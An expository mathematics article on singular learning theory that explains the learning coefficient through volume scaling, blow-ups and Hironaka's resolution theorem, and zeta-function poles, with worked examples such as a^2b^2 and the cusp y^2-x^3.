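# Resolution of singularities in singular learning theory: from a model's Kullback-Leibler divergence to its learning coefficient

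## The problem: how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that describes how models behave on large samples when many different parameters give the same predictions. Such models include neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models and most other models with layers or hidden variables. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing the theory in the late 1990s. Textbook large-sample results assume a single best parameter, with a loss that rises quadratically in every direction away from it. Under that assumption, the penalty for a model's complexity depends only on how many parameters it has. When the assumption fails, the penalty depends instead on the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance for error is reduced. Finding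 this coefficient requires measuring volume close to a set that may cross itself or come to a point, which is done using resolution of singularities, a tool from algebraic geometry.

### From data to the divergence

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent draws from an unknown distribution $q(x)$, the true distribution. The statistician supplies a model $p(x\mid w)$, which gives a probability density for $x$ at each parameter $w$ in a compact set $W\subset\mathbb{R}^d$, and a prior $\varphi(w)$, a density on $W$ that encodes which parameters seem plausible before any data arrive. The average loss of a parameter on the sample is

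$$L_n(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(X_i\mid w),$$

and $L(w)$ is the expectation of the same quantity. Let $w_0$ be a parameter that minimises $L$. There may be many of these. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, assumes that they all give one and the same distribution $p_0(x)$, and defines

$$K(w) = \int q(x)\,\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x\mid w)}\,dx = L(w)-L(w_0).$$

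$K(w)$ is the average log likelihood per observation that we lose by predicting with $w$ instead of the best distribution in the model. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly on the optimal set $W_0=\{w : K(w)=0\}$. If the model contains $q$, then $K(w)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p(\cdot\mid w)$. For a regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is the mean squared difference between the true function and the fitted one, divided by $2\sigma^2$.

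The quantity to be approximated is the free energy,

$$F_n = -\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Here $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ is the likelihood of the sample at $w$, the product of the $n$ densities $p(X_i\mid w)$. Its average over the prior is the marginal likelihood, the density that the model and prior together assign to the whole sample before any fitting. In Bayesian model comparison, a lower free energy is better. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) also links free energy to prediction, using the identity that the expected increase from $F_n$ to $F_{n+1}$ equals the expected loss on the next observation when one predicts with the posterior average.

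Taking out the loss at $w_0$ gives

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) - \log\int_W e^{-nK_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $K_n$ is the sample average whose expectation is $K$. The first term has nothing to do with the shape of the parameter space. Everything geometric sits in the second, and the natural first step is to put $K$ in place of $K_n$ and ask how $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ shrinks as $n$ grows. This is less reckless than it looks. When the model contains the true distribution, the substitution moves the average free energy by no more than a constant, as Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, showed in 2000.

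### The bowl, and where it breaks

Suppose $W_0$ is a single point inside $W$ and the Hessian $J$ of $K$ there (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite. Then $K$ looks like a bowl. Away from $w_0$ it stays above some positive constant $c$, so the integrand there is at most $e^{-nc}$ and drops out. Close to $w_0$ the prior is nearly constant and $K(w)\approx\frac12 (w-w_0)^\top J\,(w-w_0)$, which leaves a Gaussian integral:

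$$\int_W e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; \varphi(w_0)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}(\det J)^{-1/2}.$$

The negative logarithm of this is $\frac d2\log n$ plus a constant. This is the Laplace approximation, and it gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) its penalty of $\frac12\log n$ per parameter. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, interprets the total penalty geometrically as minus the log of the prior volume of the ball where the posterior concentrates, which has radius about $n^{-1/2}$ and prior volume about $n^{-d/2}$.

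When the model contains $q$, $J$ is the Fisher information matrix at $w_0$. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Otherwise it is singular. Failing the first condition can be harmless. If $W_0$ consists of two separate points and $J$ is positive definite at each, the integral roughly doubles and the free energy changes by a constant.

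The formula above fails if the Hessian $J$ has a zero eigenvalue. Then $\det J=0$, so the right-hand side is infinite, but the left-hand side is finite because it is the integral of a bounded function against a probability density. Counting only the nonzero eigenvalues fixes the formula when the remaining directions are free parameters that have no effect, since these can be deleted. It fails for $K(w)=w^4$ in one dimension, where the Hessian at zero vanishes and the count would be zero, even though $K$ depends on $w$. The explanatory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* makes this its main argument for abandoning Hessian rank as a measure of dimension.

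The failure is visible in simulation. In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) studied a mixture of two unit-variance normal distributions with three unknowns, the mixing weight and the two means. They drew 200 samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 100 and computed each marginal likelihood by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. They then plotted twice the log of the ratio between the marginal likelihood and the likelihood of the true distribution against $\log n$. The slope was −2.98 for data from a two-component mixture, close to the −3 that three parameters should give, but −1.62 for data from a single standard normal.

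Both runs used the same model, but in the second the optimal parameters fill whole lines: both means can be zero with any weight, or one component can have weight zero and any mean. Large-sample theory for that case gives −1.5, a penalty of $\frac34\log n$ instead of $\frac32\log n$. Whether the bowl picture holds therefore depends on both the model and the truth.

### Measuring volume instead

A quantity that survives all this is the prior volume of the nearly optimal parameters,

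$$V(\varepsilon)=\int_{K(w)<\varepsilon}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

the probability that a parameter drawn from the prior has divergence below $\varepsilon$. Its connection with the free energy is direct. The factor $e^{-nK}$ is close to one where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and negligible where $K$ is well above it, so the integral should be about $V(1/n)$. The exact version follows from writing $e^{-nK(w)}$ as $\int_{nK(w)}^\infty e^{-s}\,ds$ and swapping the order of integration:

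$$\int_W e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,V(s/n)\,ds .$$

For real analytic $K$ (equal to a convergent power series near every point) and a smooth positive prior, the volume always behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon)\sim C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}\qquad(\varepsilon\to0),$$

with $C>0$, a positive rational number $\lambda$ and an integer $m$ between 1 and $d$. This defines the learning coefficient $\lambda$ and its multiplicity $m$. That no other behaviour can occur is far from obvious, and the proof rests on Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities. Granting it, the formula for the integral gives $C\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ to leading order, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant.

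When $K$ is a quadratic bowl, $\{K<\varepsilon\}$ is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its volume is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which gives $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. For $K=w^4$ on an interval around zero, the set is $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$, half the value for $K=w^2$. Because $2\lambda=d$ in the quadratic case, people describe $2\lambda$ as an effective dimension, which can be a fraction.

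The Hessian still constrains the local exponent. At an interior point of $W_0$ where the Hessian has rank $r$, the exponent is at least $r/2$, because $K$ grows at least as fast as a sum of $r$ squares. In the Gaussian regression setting, it is also at most $(d+r)/4$. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) uses this upper bound to show that a drop in rank lowers $\lambda$. Second derivatives alone do not determine where the exponent lies between the two bounds.

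### A product of two parameters

Take the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$, with parameters $a$ and $b$, Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a true function that is zero. The squared difference between fit and truth at input $x$ is $a^2b^2x^2$, so

$$K(a,b)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{2\sigma^2}\,a^2b^2 .$$

The constant in front rescales $\varepsilon$ without changing $\lambda$ or $m$, so we can set it to one. The optimal set is the two axes, $a=0$ and $b=0$. The Hessian has rank one everywhere on the axes except at the origin, where it is the zero matrix.

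Put a uniform prior on the unit square $0\le a,b\le1$. (The square from −1 to 1 gives the same answer by symmetry.) With $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon$, the condition $a^2b^2<\varepsilon$ becomes $ab<\delta$. Fix $b$. If $b\le\delta$, every $a$ in the interval qualifies, which contributes an area of $\delta$. If $b>\delta$, the condition is $a<\delta/b$. Altogether

$$V=\delta+\int_\delta^1\frac{\delta}{b}\,db=\delta\left(1+\log\frac1\delta\right)=\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

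Hence $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, whereas a regular model with two parameters has $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$. The difference in volume is already large at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, where the region $a^2b^2<\varepsilon$ takes up about 5.6% of the square and the disk $a^2+b^2<\varepsilon$ takes up less than 0.01%.

Along a stretch of the axis $a=0$ away from the corner, say $b$ between $\frac12$ and 1, the region is a strip of area $\delta\log2$. A model in which only one of the two parameters affected the divergence would give the same scaling, which accounts for $\lambda=1/2$. The next stretch, $b$ between $\frac14$ and $\frac12$, is half as long and twice as wide, so it also contributes $\delta\log2$. The same holds for each further halving until $b$ reaches $\delta$. The logarithm comes from the number of these stretches, about $\log_2(1/\delta)$, most of which lie close to the crossing of the axes.

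*Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) derives the same volume using only probability. If $a$ is uniform on the unit interval, then $-\log a^2$ has an exponential distribution with rate $\frac12$. So $-\log K$ is the sum of two independent exponential variables with that rate, which has a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate $\frac12$. The probability that it exceeds $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is exactly the $V$ above. In this treatment, $\lambda$ is the rate of a gamma distribution and $m$ is its shape.

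The optimal set $W_0$ does not by itself determine how the volume scales. The scaling also depends on how steeply $K$ rises away from $W_0$, which can vary from point to point. For example, the function $a^2b^4$ vanishes on the same two axes, but the same integration gives $V=2\varepsilon^{1/4}-\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/4$ and $m=1$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives another pair of losses that share a zero set but differ in how volume scales.

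$\lambda$ and $m$ also depend on the true function. If the true slope is some $c\neq0$ that the model can reach inside the square, the optimal set is the smooth curve $ab=c$, with no crossing, so $m$ falls to 1 while $\lambda$ stays at $1/2$. In a variant that Graziani works out, the model's function is $ba^rx^r$ with $r\ge2$, and $\lambda$ is $1/2$ when the true value of $ba^r$ is nonzero but $1/(2r)$ when it is zero.

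This toy example also appears in real models. Bhattacharya and colleagues quote a one-unit neural network from Watanabe, $y=a\tanh(bx)+\text{noise}$. A change of the variable $b$ turns its Kullback-Leibler divergence into exactly $a^2b^2$. Low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large network with relatively little compute, writes the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) applies singular learning theory to this method.

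### The formula to aim at

With the real, random data restored, the theorem that justifies the effort is

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. Watanabe's conditions include analyticity of the log likelihood ratio and a bound on its mean square in terms of its mean. For a regular model $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, and the penalty is that of BIC. For $y=abx$ with target zero the penalty is $\frac12\log n-\log\log n$, where counting parameters would have given $\log n$. The same coefficient governs prediction. When the model contains the truth, the expected divergence from $q$ to the Bayesian predictive distribution is $\lambda/n$ to leading order, so a smaller $\lambda$ means faster learning, and hence the name.

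The link to algebraic geometry dates from Watanabe's 1999 paper *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*. He proved the expansion for the average free energy and showed that resolution of singularities yields $\lambda$ and $m$ by an algorithm. His worked example was a network with two hidden units, $a\tanh(bx)+c\tanh(dx)$, again with a true function of zero. The network has four parameters, so the regular penalty would be $2\log n$, but the true coefficient of $\log n$ is $2/3$.

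The 2000 paper also cautioned that the inequality $\lambda\le d/2$ requires a prior that is positive on the optimal set. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the determinant of the Fisher information, is zero at the singularities, and under this prior $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$.

Direct integration was easy for $a^2b^2$ because $K$ was already a product of powers. For most models it is not, so we first resolve $K$ by changing coordinates until it becomes such a product. We then find the coefficient and multiplicity from the largest pole of a zeta function, the integral of $K(w)^z$ against the prior. Next, we put the random data back and confirm that the fluctuations of $K_n$ around $K$ change only the bounded term. We then compute the coefficient and multiplicity for actual models, by hand or by machine. Finally, we check the assumptions, especially analyticity, since networks built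 from ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input) do not satisfy it in general.

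## Hironaka's theorem for real analytic functions

In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that singularities can always be resolved over the real and complex numbers. For a real analytic function that is not identically zero, this means that suitable new coordinates bring it into normal crossing form. Near every point, the function then equals a product of powers of the coordinates times a factor that never vanishes.

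An ordinary invertible change of coordinates cannot turn $x^2+y^2$ into a product of powers, because $x^2+y^2$ vanishes at a single point of the plane, whereas a product such as $u^2$ or $u^2v^4$ vanishes along whole lines. The map from the new coordinates to the old ones therefore has to collapse a line onto a point. A blow-up does this, and by Hironaka's theorem, finitely many blow-ups are enough on a compact set.

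### Blowing up the origin of the plane

Put $x=u$ and $y=uv$. Then $v=y/x$ is the slope of the line from the origin through $(x,y)$, and $u$ fixes the position along that line. The map is one-to-one wherever $u\neq0$ and sends the entire line $u=0$ to the origin. Substituting gives

$$x^2+y^2=u^2(1+v^2),\qquad dx\,dy=|u|\,du\,dv .$$

The factor $1+v^2$ is at least 1, so the function is in normal crossing form. The Jacobian determinant $u$ measures how much the map shrinks area. In the new coordinates the strip $|u|<\delta$, $|v|<1$ has area $4\delta$, but its image is two triangles that touch at the origin and have total area $2\delta^2$.

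Vertical lines have no finite slope, so we cover them with a second coordinate patch, $x=\tilde u\tilde v$, $y=\tilde v$. By symmetry, the function becomes $\tilde v^2(1+\tilde u^2)$ with Jacobian $\tilde v$. Each patch is called a chart. The charts overlap, but for integration we can restrict them to $|v|\le1$ and $|\tilde u|\le1$, which covers every direction once apart from the boundary lines of slope $\pm1$.

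The lines $u=0$ and $\tilde v=0$ join to form one closed curve, the exceptional divisor, with one point for each direction through the origin. The surface around this curve is a Möbius strip, though calculations need only the charts.

The same construction works along larger sets. Fadinger-Held and Windisch (2026), in *Estimation of Calculation Errors and Resolution of Singularities*, give the rule for the subspace $x_1=\dots=x_r=0$ of $\mathbb{R}^d$. There are $r$ charts, and the $i$-th keeps $x_i$, replaces each other $x_j$ with $j\le r$ by $x_jx_i$, and has Jacobian $x_i^{r-1}$. In the first chart, blowing up the origin of $\mathbb{R}^d$ turns $x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$ into $x_1^2(1+x_2^2+\dots+x_d^2)$ with Jacobian $x_1^{d-1}$, so the quadratic divergence of a regular model needs no further blow-ups.

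### The cusp in three blow-ups

Most functions need more than one step. The standard small example is the cusp

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^3,$$

whose zero set is a curve with a sharp point at the origin. Since $f$ takes both signs it cannot be a divergence, but its square can. A regression with slope $b^2-a^3$ and true slope zero has $K$ proportional to $(b^2-a^3)^2$. Squaring doubles the powers of the function and leaves the Jacobian alone, so it is enough to resolve $f$.

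**First blow-up.** With $x=u$, $y=uv$,

$$f=u^2(v^2-u),\qquad \text{Jacobian } u .$$

In the other chart $f$ is $\tilde v^2(1-\tilde u^3\tilde v)$. The factor in parentheses equals 1 on the exceptional divisor $\tilde v=0$, so that chart needs no further blow-up. In the chart shown, the curve has become the parabola $u=v^2$, which is smooth but tangent to the exceptional divisor $u=0$. Two tangent curves cannot both be coordinate axes, so $f$ is not yet in normal crossing form in this chart.

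**Second blow-up.** The parabola touches the divisor at $u=v=0$, so we blow up that point. The chart that contains their common direction is $u=st$, $v=t$. The old Jacobian $u=st$ gets multiplied by the new one, $t$:

$$f=s^2t^3(t-s),\qquad \text{Jacobian } st^2 .$$

The other chart gives $s^3(st^2-1)$ with Jacobian $s^2$, and needs no more work. In the first chart the tangency is gone, but the three lines $s=0$, $t=0$ and $s=t$ now pass through the origin, and a normal crossing in the plane allows only two.

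**Third blow-up.** Setting $s=p$, $t=pq$ separates the lines according to their slopes:

$$f=p^6q^3(q-1),\qquad \text{Jacobian } p^4q^2 .$$

The remaining chart, $s=pq$, $t=q$, gives $p^2q^6(1-p)$ with Jacobian $pq^4$. Near any point of either chart, at most two factors vanish, and their zero sets cross transversally. The factor $q-1$ can serve as a coordinate near $q=1$, so $f$ is in normal crossing form everywhere.

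Multiplying out the three substitutions gives $x=p^2q$ and $y=p^3q^2$. As a check, $y^2-x^3=p^6q^4-p^6q^3$, as expected. On $q=1$ the map reduces to $x=p^2$, $y=p^3$, the usual parametrisation of the cusp.

Let $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ denote the exceptional divisors in order of appearance. The resolution data needed for the volume calculation fit in one table.

| Hypersurface | Power of $f$ | Power of the Jacobian, plus one |
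|---|---|---|
| $E_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $E_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| $E_3$ | 6 | 5 |
| The curve itself | 1 | 1 |

The numbers in the row for $E_3$ describe how $f$ and areas scale. Multiplying $x$ by $c^2$ and $y$ by $c^3$ multiplies $f$ by $c^6$ and areas by $c^5$. Fadinger-Held and Windisch do the same resolution with the variables swapped and get a volume exponent of $5/6$, which is the smallest ratio of the second number to the first in any row. The reason the smallest ratio gives the exponent comes from the zeta function.

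### Resolving a curve and resolving a function

"Resolution of singularities" has two meanings. In the first, resolving the curve $y^2=x^3$ means finding a smooth curve that maps onto it and agrees with it away from the sharp point. One blow-up is enough, because it replaces the cusp with the smooth parabola $u=v^2$. The second, stronger meaning is log resolution, which makes the function $f$ a product of powers and takes all three blow-ups. Not every resolution of the curve gives a log resolution, but Fadinger-Held and Windisch note that every log resolution gives a resolution of the curve. To obtain it, one removes the exceptional divisors from the zero set and takes the closure of what is left.

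Learning theory needs the log resolution because the shape of $W_0$ alone does not determine $\lambda$, as $a^2b^2$ and $a^2b^4$ showed. Stopping after the first blow-up and using only $E_1$ and the curve would give ratios of 1 and 1 and miss the $5/6$. The function $x^2+y^2$ is a more extreme case. Its real zero set is a single point, with nothing to smooth out, but the function still needs a blow-up.

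### The theorem, and what each condition buys

Let $K\ge0$ be real analytic on a connected open set that contains the compact parameter set $W$, and suppose that $K$ is not identically zero. Then there are a $d$-dimensional real analytic manifold $U$ and a proper real analytic map $g$ from $U$ onto that open set with the following property. Around every point of $U$ where $K(g(u))=0$ there are local coordinates in which

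$$K(g(u))=u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d},\qquad \det g'(u)=b(u)\,u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d},$$

where the $k_j$ and $h_j$ are non-negative integers and $b$ never vanishes. Away from the zero set of $K$, the map $g$ is an analytic isomorphism. In the shorthand of the learning theory literature, $K(g(u))=u^{2k}$ with Jacobian $b(u)u^h$.

Watanabe's 2000 paper has a positive analytic factor $a(u)$ in front of the product and does not require even exponents. The simpler form follows from this one. All exponents must be even, because changing the sign of a coordinate with an odd exponent would make $K$ negative. Let $u_1$ be a coordinate with $k_1>0$. Since $a(u)$ is positive, its $2k_1$-th root is analytic, so we can absorb $a(u)$ by using $u_1a(u)^{1/(2k_1)}$ as the new first coordinate. This changes $b$ but not the exponents.

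Properness means that the preimage of every compact set is compact. Since $W$ is compact, so is $g^{-1}(W)$, and finitely many coordinate boxes cover it. An integral over $W$ therefore becomes a finite sum of integrals over boxes, and the learning coefficient is the minimum of a finite list of ratios. With infinitely many charts, the ratios might have no minimum. Properness also excludes the trivial solution in which $U$ is the region where $K>0$ and $g$ is the inclusion map. $K\circ g$ would then have no zeros, so the condition on them would hold vacuously, but all information about $W_0$ would be lost.

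The isomorphism condition preserves integrals. The zero set of a nonzero analytic function has volume zero, so leaving it out changes nothing, and every other parameter has exactly one preimage. Hence for any integrable function $F$,

$$\int_W F(w)\,dw=\int_{g^{-1}(W)}F(g(u))\,|\det g'(u)|\,du .$$

Taking $F=e^{-nK}\varphi$ transfers the whole problem to $U$. A smooth prior stays smooth there, because $g$ is analytic.

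The condition on the Jacobian is needed as well as the one on $K$, because the variables in the integral would not separate if $K\circ g$ were a product of powers but the Jacobian had zeros of some other shape. Blow-ups meet the Jacobian condition as long as, for each new centre (the set being blown up), some coordinate system describes both the centre and the existing exceptional divisors by setting coordinates to zero.

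If optimal parameters lie on the boundary of $W$, one has to resolve the product of $K$ with the functions whose signs define $W$, so that the boundary also lines up with the coordinate hyperplanes. The earlier example, $a^2b^2$ on the unit square, needs no blow-up because the function is already a monomial and the edges through the origin are already the axes. In this case $g$ is the identity, both $k_j$ are 1 and both $h_j$ are 0.

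### Why the blow-ups come to an end

A sequence of blow-ups may never end if the centres are chosen badly. The Whitney umbrella, $x^2-y^2z=0$, is singular along the whole $z$-axis and looks worst at the origin. Blowing up the origin gives $z^2(x^2-y^2z)$ in the chart $x\to xz$, $y\to yz$, which is the original function times $z^2$. Blowing up the $z$-axis instead gives $y^2(x^2-z)$ in one chart, and the surface $z=x^2$ is smooth. A proof therefore needs a rule for choosing the centre and a quantity that decreases at every step.

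The order of a function at a point, the lowest degree in its Taylor expansion there, is the natural starting point for measuring a singularity, but it can stay the same when a blow-up simplifies the singularity. For example, $y^2-x^5$ has order 2 at the origin. The first blow-up produces $u^2(v^2-u^3)$, where the second factor still has order 2, but the other exponent has dropped from 5 to 3.

Hironaka's induction on the number of variables captures that improvement, and later authors made the mechanism explicit. Suppose $f$ has order $\mu$ at a point. After a linear change of coordinates and division by a nonvanishing factor, we can write

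$$f=y^\mu+a_1y^{\mu-1}+a_2y^{\mu-2}+\dots+a_\mu,$$

where the $a_i$ depend only on the other variables. Replacing $y$ by $y-a_1/\mu$ removes the $a_1$ term. Now differentiate $\mu-1$ times in $y$. The result is $\mu!\,y$, and it must vanish wherever $f$ still has order $\mu$. So the hypersurface $y=0$ contains all the nearby points of order $\mu$, and it goes on containing them after permissible blow-ups, for as long as any are left. It is a hypersurface of maximal contact.

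On this hypersurface, $f$ has order $\mu$ exactly where each $a_i$ has order at least $i$. This condition involves functions with one variable fewer, so the induction hypothesis applies. Solving the smaller problem lowers the order of $f$ below $\mu$, and the argument then repeats with the lower order. For $y^2-x^5$, the hypersurface is $y=0$ and the smaller problem concerns $x^5$, whose exponent falls to 3 and then to 1.

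The resolution process has to keep track of the exceptional divisors at every stage. In the umbrella, the hypersurface of maximal contact is $x=0$, and the function left on it is $y^2z$, which has order 3 at the origin. After blowing up the origin, we get $y^2z$ again, but $z=0$ is now an exceptional divisor. Removing the factor $z$ leaves $y^2$, which has order 2. The blow-up therefore made progress, but we can only see this if we have a record of the earlier blow-ups.

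The record is also why the cusp needed a second and third blow-up when its curve was already smooth. The full invariant is a list containing the order, the number of older exceptional divisors through the point, and then the same data for the lower-dimensional problem on the hypersurface. One compares lists in dictionary order, and each blow-up makes the largest list smaller.

This sketch omits some technical work. A hypersurface of maximal contact exists only locally and is not unique, so different choices might lead to different centres. Hironaka dealt with this through a long and intricate induction. Around 1990 Orlando Villamayor, and independently Edward Bierstone and Pierre Milman, gave constructive versions in which the invariant does not depend on the choices. One computes the invariant, blows up the set where it is largest, and repeats. Because the invariant is local, the centres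 found in different patches agree where the patches overlap. Some later proofs are about a tenth as long as the original.

Włodarczyk (2026), in *Resolution Except for the Normal-Crossing Locus and Galois actions*, constructs a canonical resolution algorithm from weighted blow-ups, which scale different coordinates at different rates. For the cusp with $x>0$, the single substitution $x=p^2$, $y=p^3q$ gives $f=p^6(q^2-1)$ with Jacobian $2p^4$, which is the decisive row of the table in one step. However, $(p,q)$ and $(-p,-q)$ map to the same point, so the resolved space has to record such symmetries. Włodarczyk's construction therefore uses a Deligne-Mumford stack, a kind of space that includes this information.

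### What the theorem does not give

A resolution is not unique. For example, after resolving the cusp, we could also blow up the point where $E_3$ meets the curve. Near that point the function is $p^6r$ up to a nonvanishing factor, with $r=q-1$, and the Jacobian is $p^4$. Substituting $r=pr'$ gives $p^7r'$ and $p^5$, which adds a row to the table with entries 7 and 6. Both numbers are sums of the entries for $E_3$ and the curve, and the ratio $6/7$ lies between $5/6$ and 1. Such unnecessary blow-ups can add rows to the table but never lower its minimum ratio. No choice of resolution can affect $\lambda$ or $m$, because the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ defines them and does not depend on $g$. The individual rows do depend on the resolution, so one should be wary of giving them a statistical meaning.

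Constructive proofs of Hironaka's theorem give algorithms that a computer can run, but every blow-up splits the problem into several charts and tends to raise the degrees of the polynomials. General-purpose resolution therefore becomes impractical for models of even modest size.

### Positive characteristic, and why learning theory did not wait for it

Hironaka's proof works in characteristic zero, meaning over number systems in which adding ones together never gives 0. In characteristic $p$, for a prime $p$, the sum of $p$ ones is 0. The step that replaces $y$ by $y-a_1/\mu$ then fails whenever $p$ divides $\mu$, because it would divide by zero, and a hypersurface of maximal contact may not exist. As a result, the invariants that fall steadily in characteristic zero can stall or even rise for a time, as Bérczi (2026) describes in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive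 Characteristic*. Mathematicians had settled dimensions up to three, but the general case stayed open for more than sixty years.

A proof of resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic arrived on December 6, 2026. (Mixed characteristic covers settings such as the integers, which have characteristic zero but give characteristic $p$ when one works modulo $p$.) In *Resolutions*, the algebraic geometers Bhargav Bhatt and János Kollár (2026) posted the proof as about 4.5 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The code also proves semistable reduction, a related theorem about families of varieties. Bhatt and Kollár received the code from an anonymous sender, compiled it over several days, and disclaim any mathematical contribution.

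Compiling is only part of checking such a proof. Antipov (2026) points out in *60 лет бессилия и 4,5 млн строк кода* that flawless code may still prove a narrower statement than the one people care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the tests this calls for when AI has written the code.

Lean users ran tests of this kind within two days, according to 凤凰网's *62年菲奖级难题“奇点消解”突破！450万行神秘代码，已通过验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. Riccardo Brasca found that the theorem in positive characteristic matched the version in a public collection of formally stated problems, with no added conditions. Others found no skipped steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A rebuild from scratch on a 248-core machine took 8 hours and 39 minutes, and all 38,409 modules passed.

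The code contains two nearly separate proofs of one main theorem, each about 5,900 modules long, and 1.49 million unused lines. As of December 8, no mathematician had worked through the argument in detail, so it was not yet clear what the proofs use in place of maximal contact.

None of this affects singular learning theory, because its model parameters and the volumes and integrals that define $\lambda$ are all real numbers. The real numbers have characteristic zero, so dividing by $\mu$ is always possible and Hironaka's 1964 theorem covers every real analytic $K$.

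## Reading the learning coefficient from the poles of a zeta function

In the resolved coordinates, $K$ is a product of powers near every point, and so is the Jacobian up to a nonvanishing factor. To turn those exponents into $\lambda$ and $m$, singular learning theory uses the zeta function of the model and prior,

$$\zeta(z)=\int_W K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw,\qquad z\in\mathbb{C}.$$

Since $K$ is bounded on the compact set $W$ and $|K^z|$ equals $K$ to the power $\mathrm{Re}\,z$, the integral converges whenever $\mathrm{Re}\,z>0$, and $\zeta$ is holomorphic there. To the left of zero, $K^z$ blows up on $W_0$, and convergence depends on how much prior volume lies close to $W_0$. Take $K=w^4$ with a uniform prior on the unit interval:

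$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1 w^{4z}\,dw=\frac{1}{4z+1}.$$

The integral converges only for $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-\frac14$, but the fraction is defined everywhere except at $z=-\frac14$, where it has a pole. A pole is a point where a function blows up like an inverse power of the distance to that point. Measuring the volume directly gave $\lambda=\frac14$ for this $K$, so the pole is at $-\lambda$. In general, the largest pole of $\zeta$ is at $-\lambda$, and its order (the inverse power with which $\zeta$ blows up) is $m$.

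### One chart at a time

Substituting $w=g(u)$ turns $\zeta$ into a finite sum of integrals over coordinate boxes. To avoid counting overlaps twice, we multiply the integrand in each box by a smooth weight, with the weights chosen to add up to one. We then split each box according to the signs of the coordinates and rescale. Every piece has the form

$$\int_{[0,1]^d}u_1^{2k_1z+h_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_dz+h_d}\,\psi(u)\,du,$$

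where the smooth function $\psi\ge0$ collects the prior, the factor $|b(u)|$ and the weight. If $\psi$ were equal to 1, the variables would separate:

$$\prod_{j=1}^d\int_0^1u_j^{2k_jz+h_j}\,du_j=\prod_{j=1}^d\frac{1}{2k_jz+h_j+1}.$$

Each coordinate with $k_j>0$ gives a pole at $z=-(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. A coordinate with $k_j=0$ gives only a constant.

*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) outlines the standard argument for a general $\psi$. The argument writes $\psi$ as a Taylor polynomial plus a remainder. In one variable, the term $u^i$ of the polynomial contributes a multiple of $1/(2kz+h+1+i)$, so it can add a pole at $-(h+1+i)/(2k)$. The remainder after $s$ terms is at most a constant times $u^s$, so its integral converges for $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-(h+1+s)/(2k)$. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, $\zeta$ extends to the whole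 complex plane apart from poles. The poles are negative rational numbers, because the $h_j$ and $k_j$ are integers, and none has order above $d$.

The poles closest to zero come from the constant terms, so

$$\lambda=\min_{\text{charts}}\ \min_{j}\ \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},\qquad m=\max_{\text{charts}}\ \#\Big\{j:\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}=\lambda\Big\},$$

with the ratio set to infinity when $k_j=0$. The charts could in principle cancel one another when we add them up. They cannot do so at $-\lambda$, because each chart's coefficient of $(z+\lambda)^{-m}$ is zero or the integral of a non-negative function, and at least one is positive. Poles further to the left have no such protection, and some of them do cancel.

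Coordinates count towards $m$ only if their hyperplanes meet inside a single chart. For example, the function $w^2(1-w)^2$ has two zeros on the unit interval, each with ratio $\frac12$. The zeros are at different points, so their contributions add instead of multiplying, and the pole at $-\frac12$ is simple.

The threshold also depends on the shape of $W$. Lin computes it for $xy^2$ at the origin, which is a corner of two triangles. Over $0\le x\le y\le1$ the zeta function is $1/\big((z+1)(3z+2)\big)$, so $\lambda=\frac23$, while over $0\le y\le x\le1$ it is $1/\big((2z+1)(3z+2)\big)$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. The values differ because of the line $y=0$, where the function vanishes to second order and the ratio is $\frac12$. This line contains an edge of the second triangle but meets the first only at the origin.

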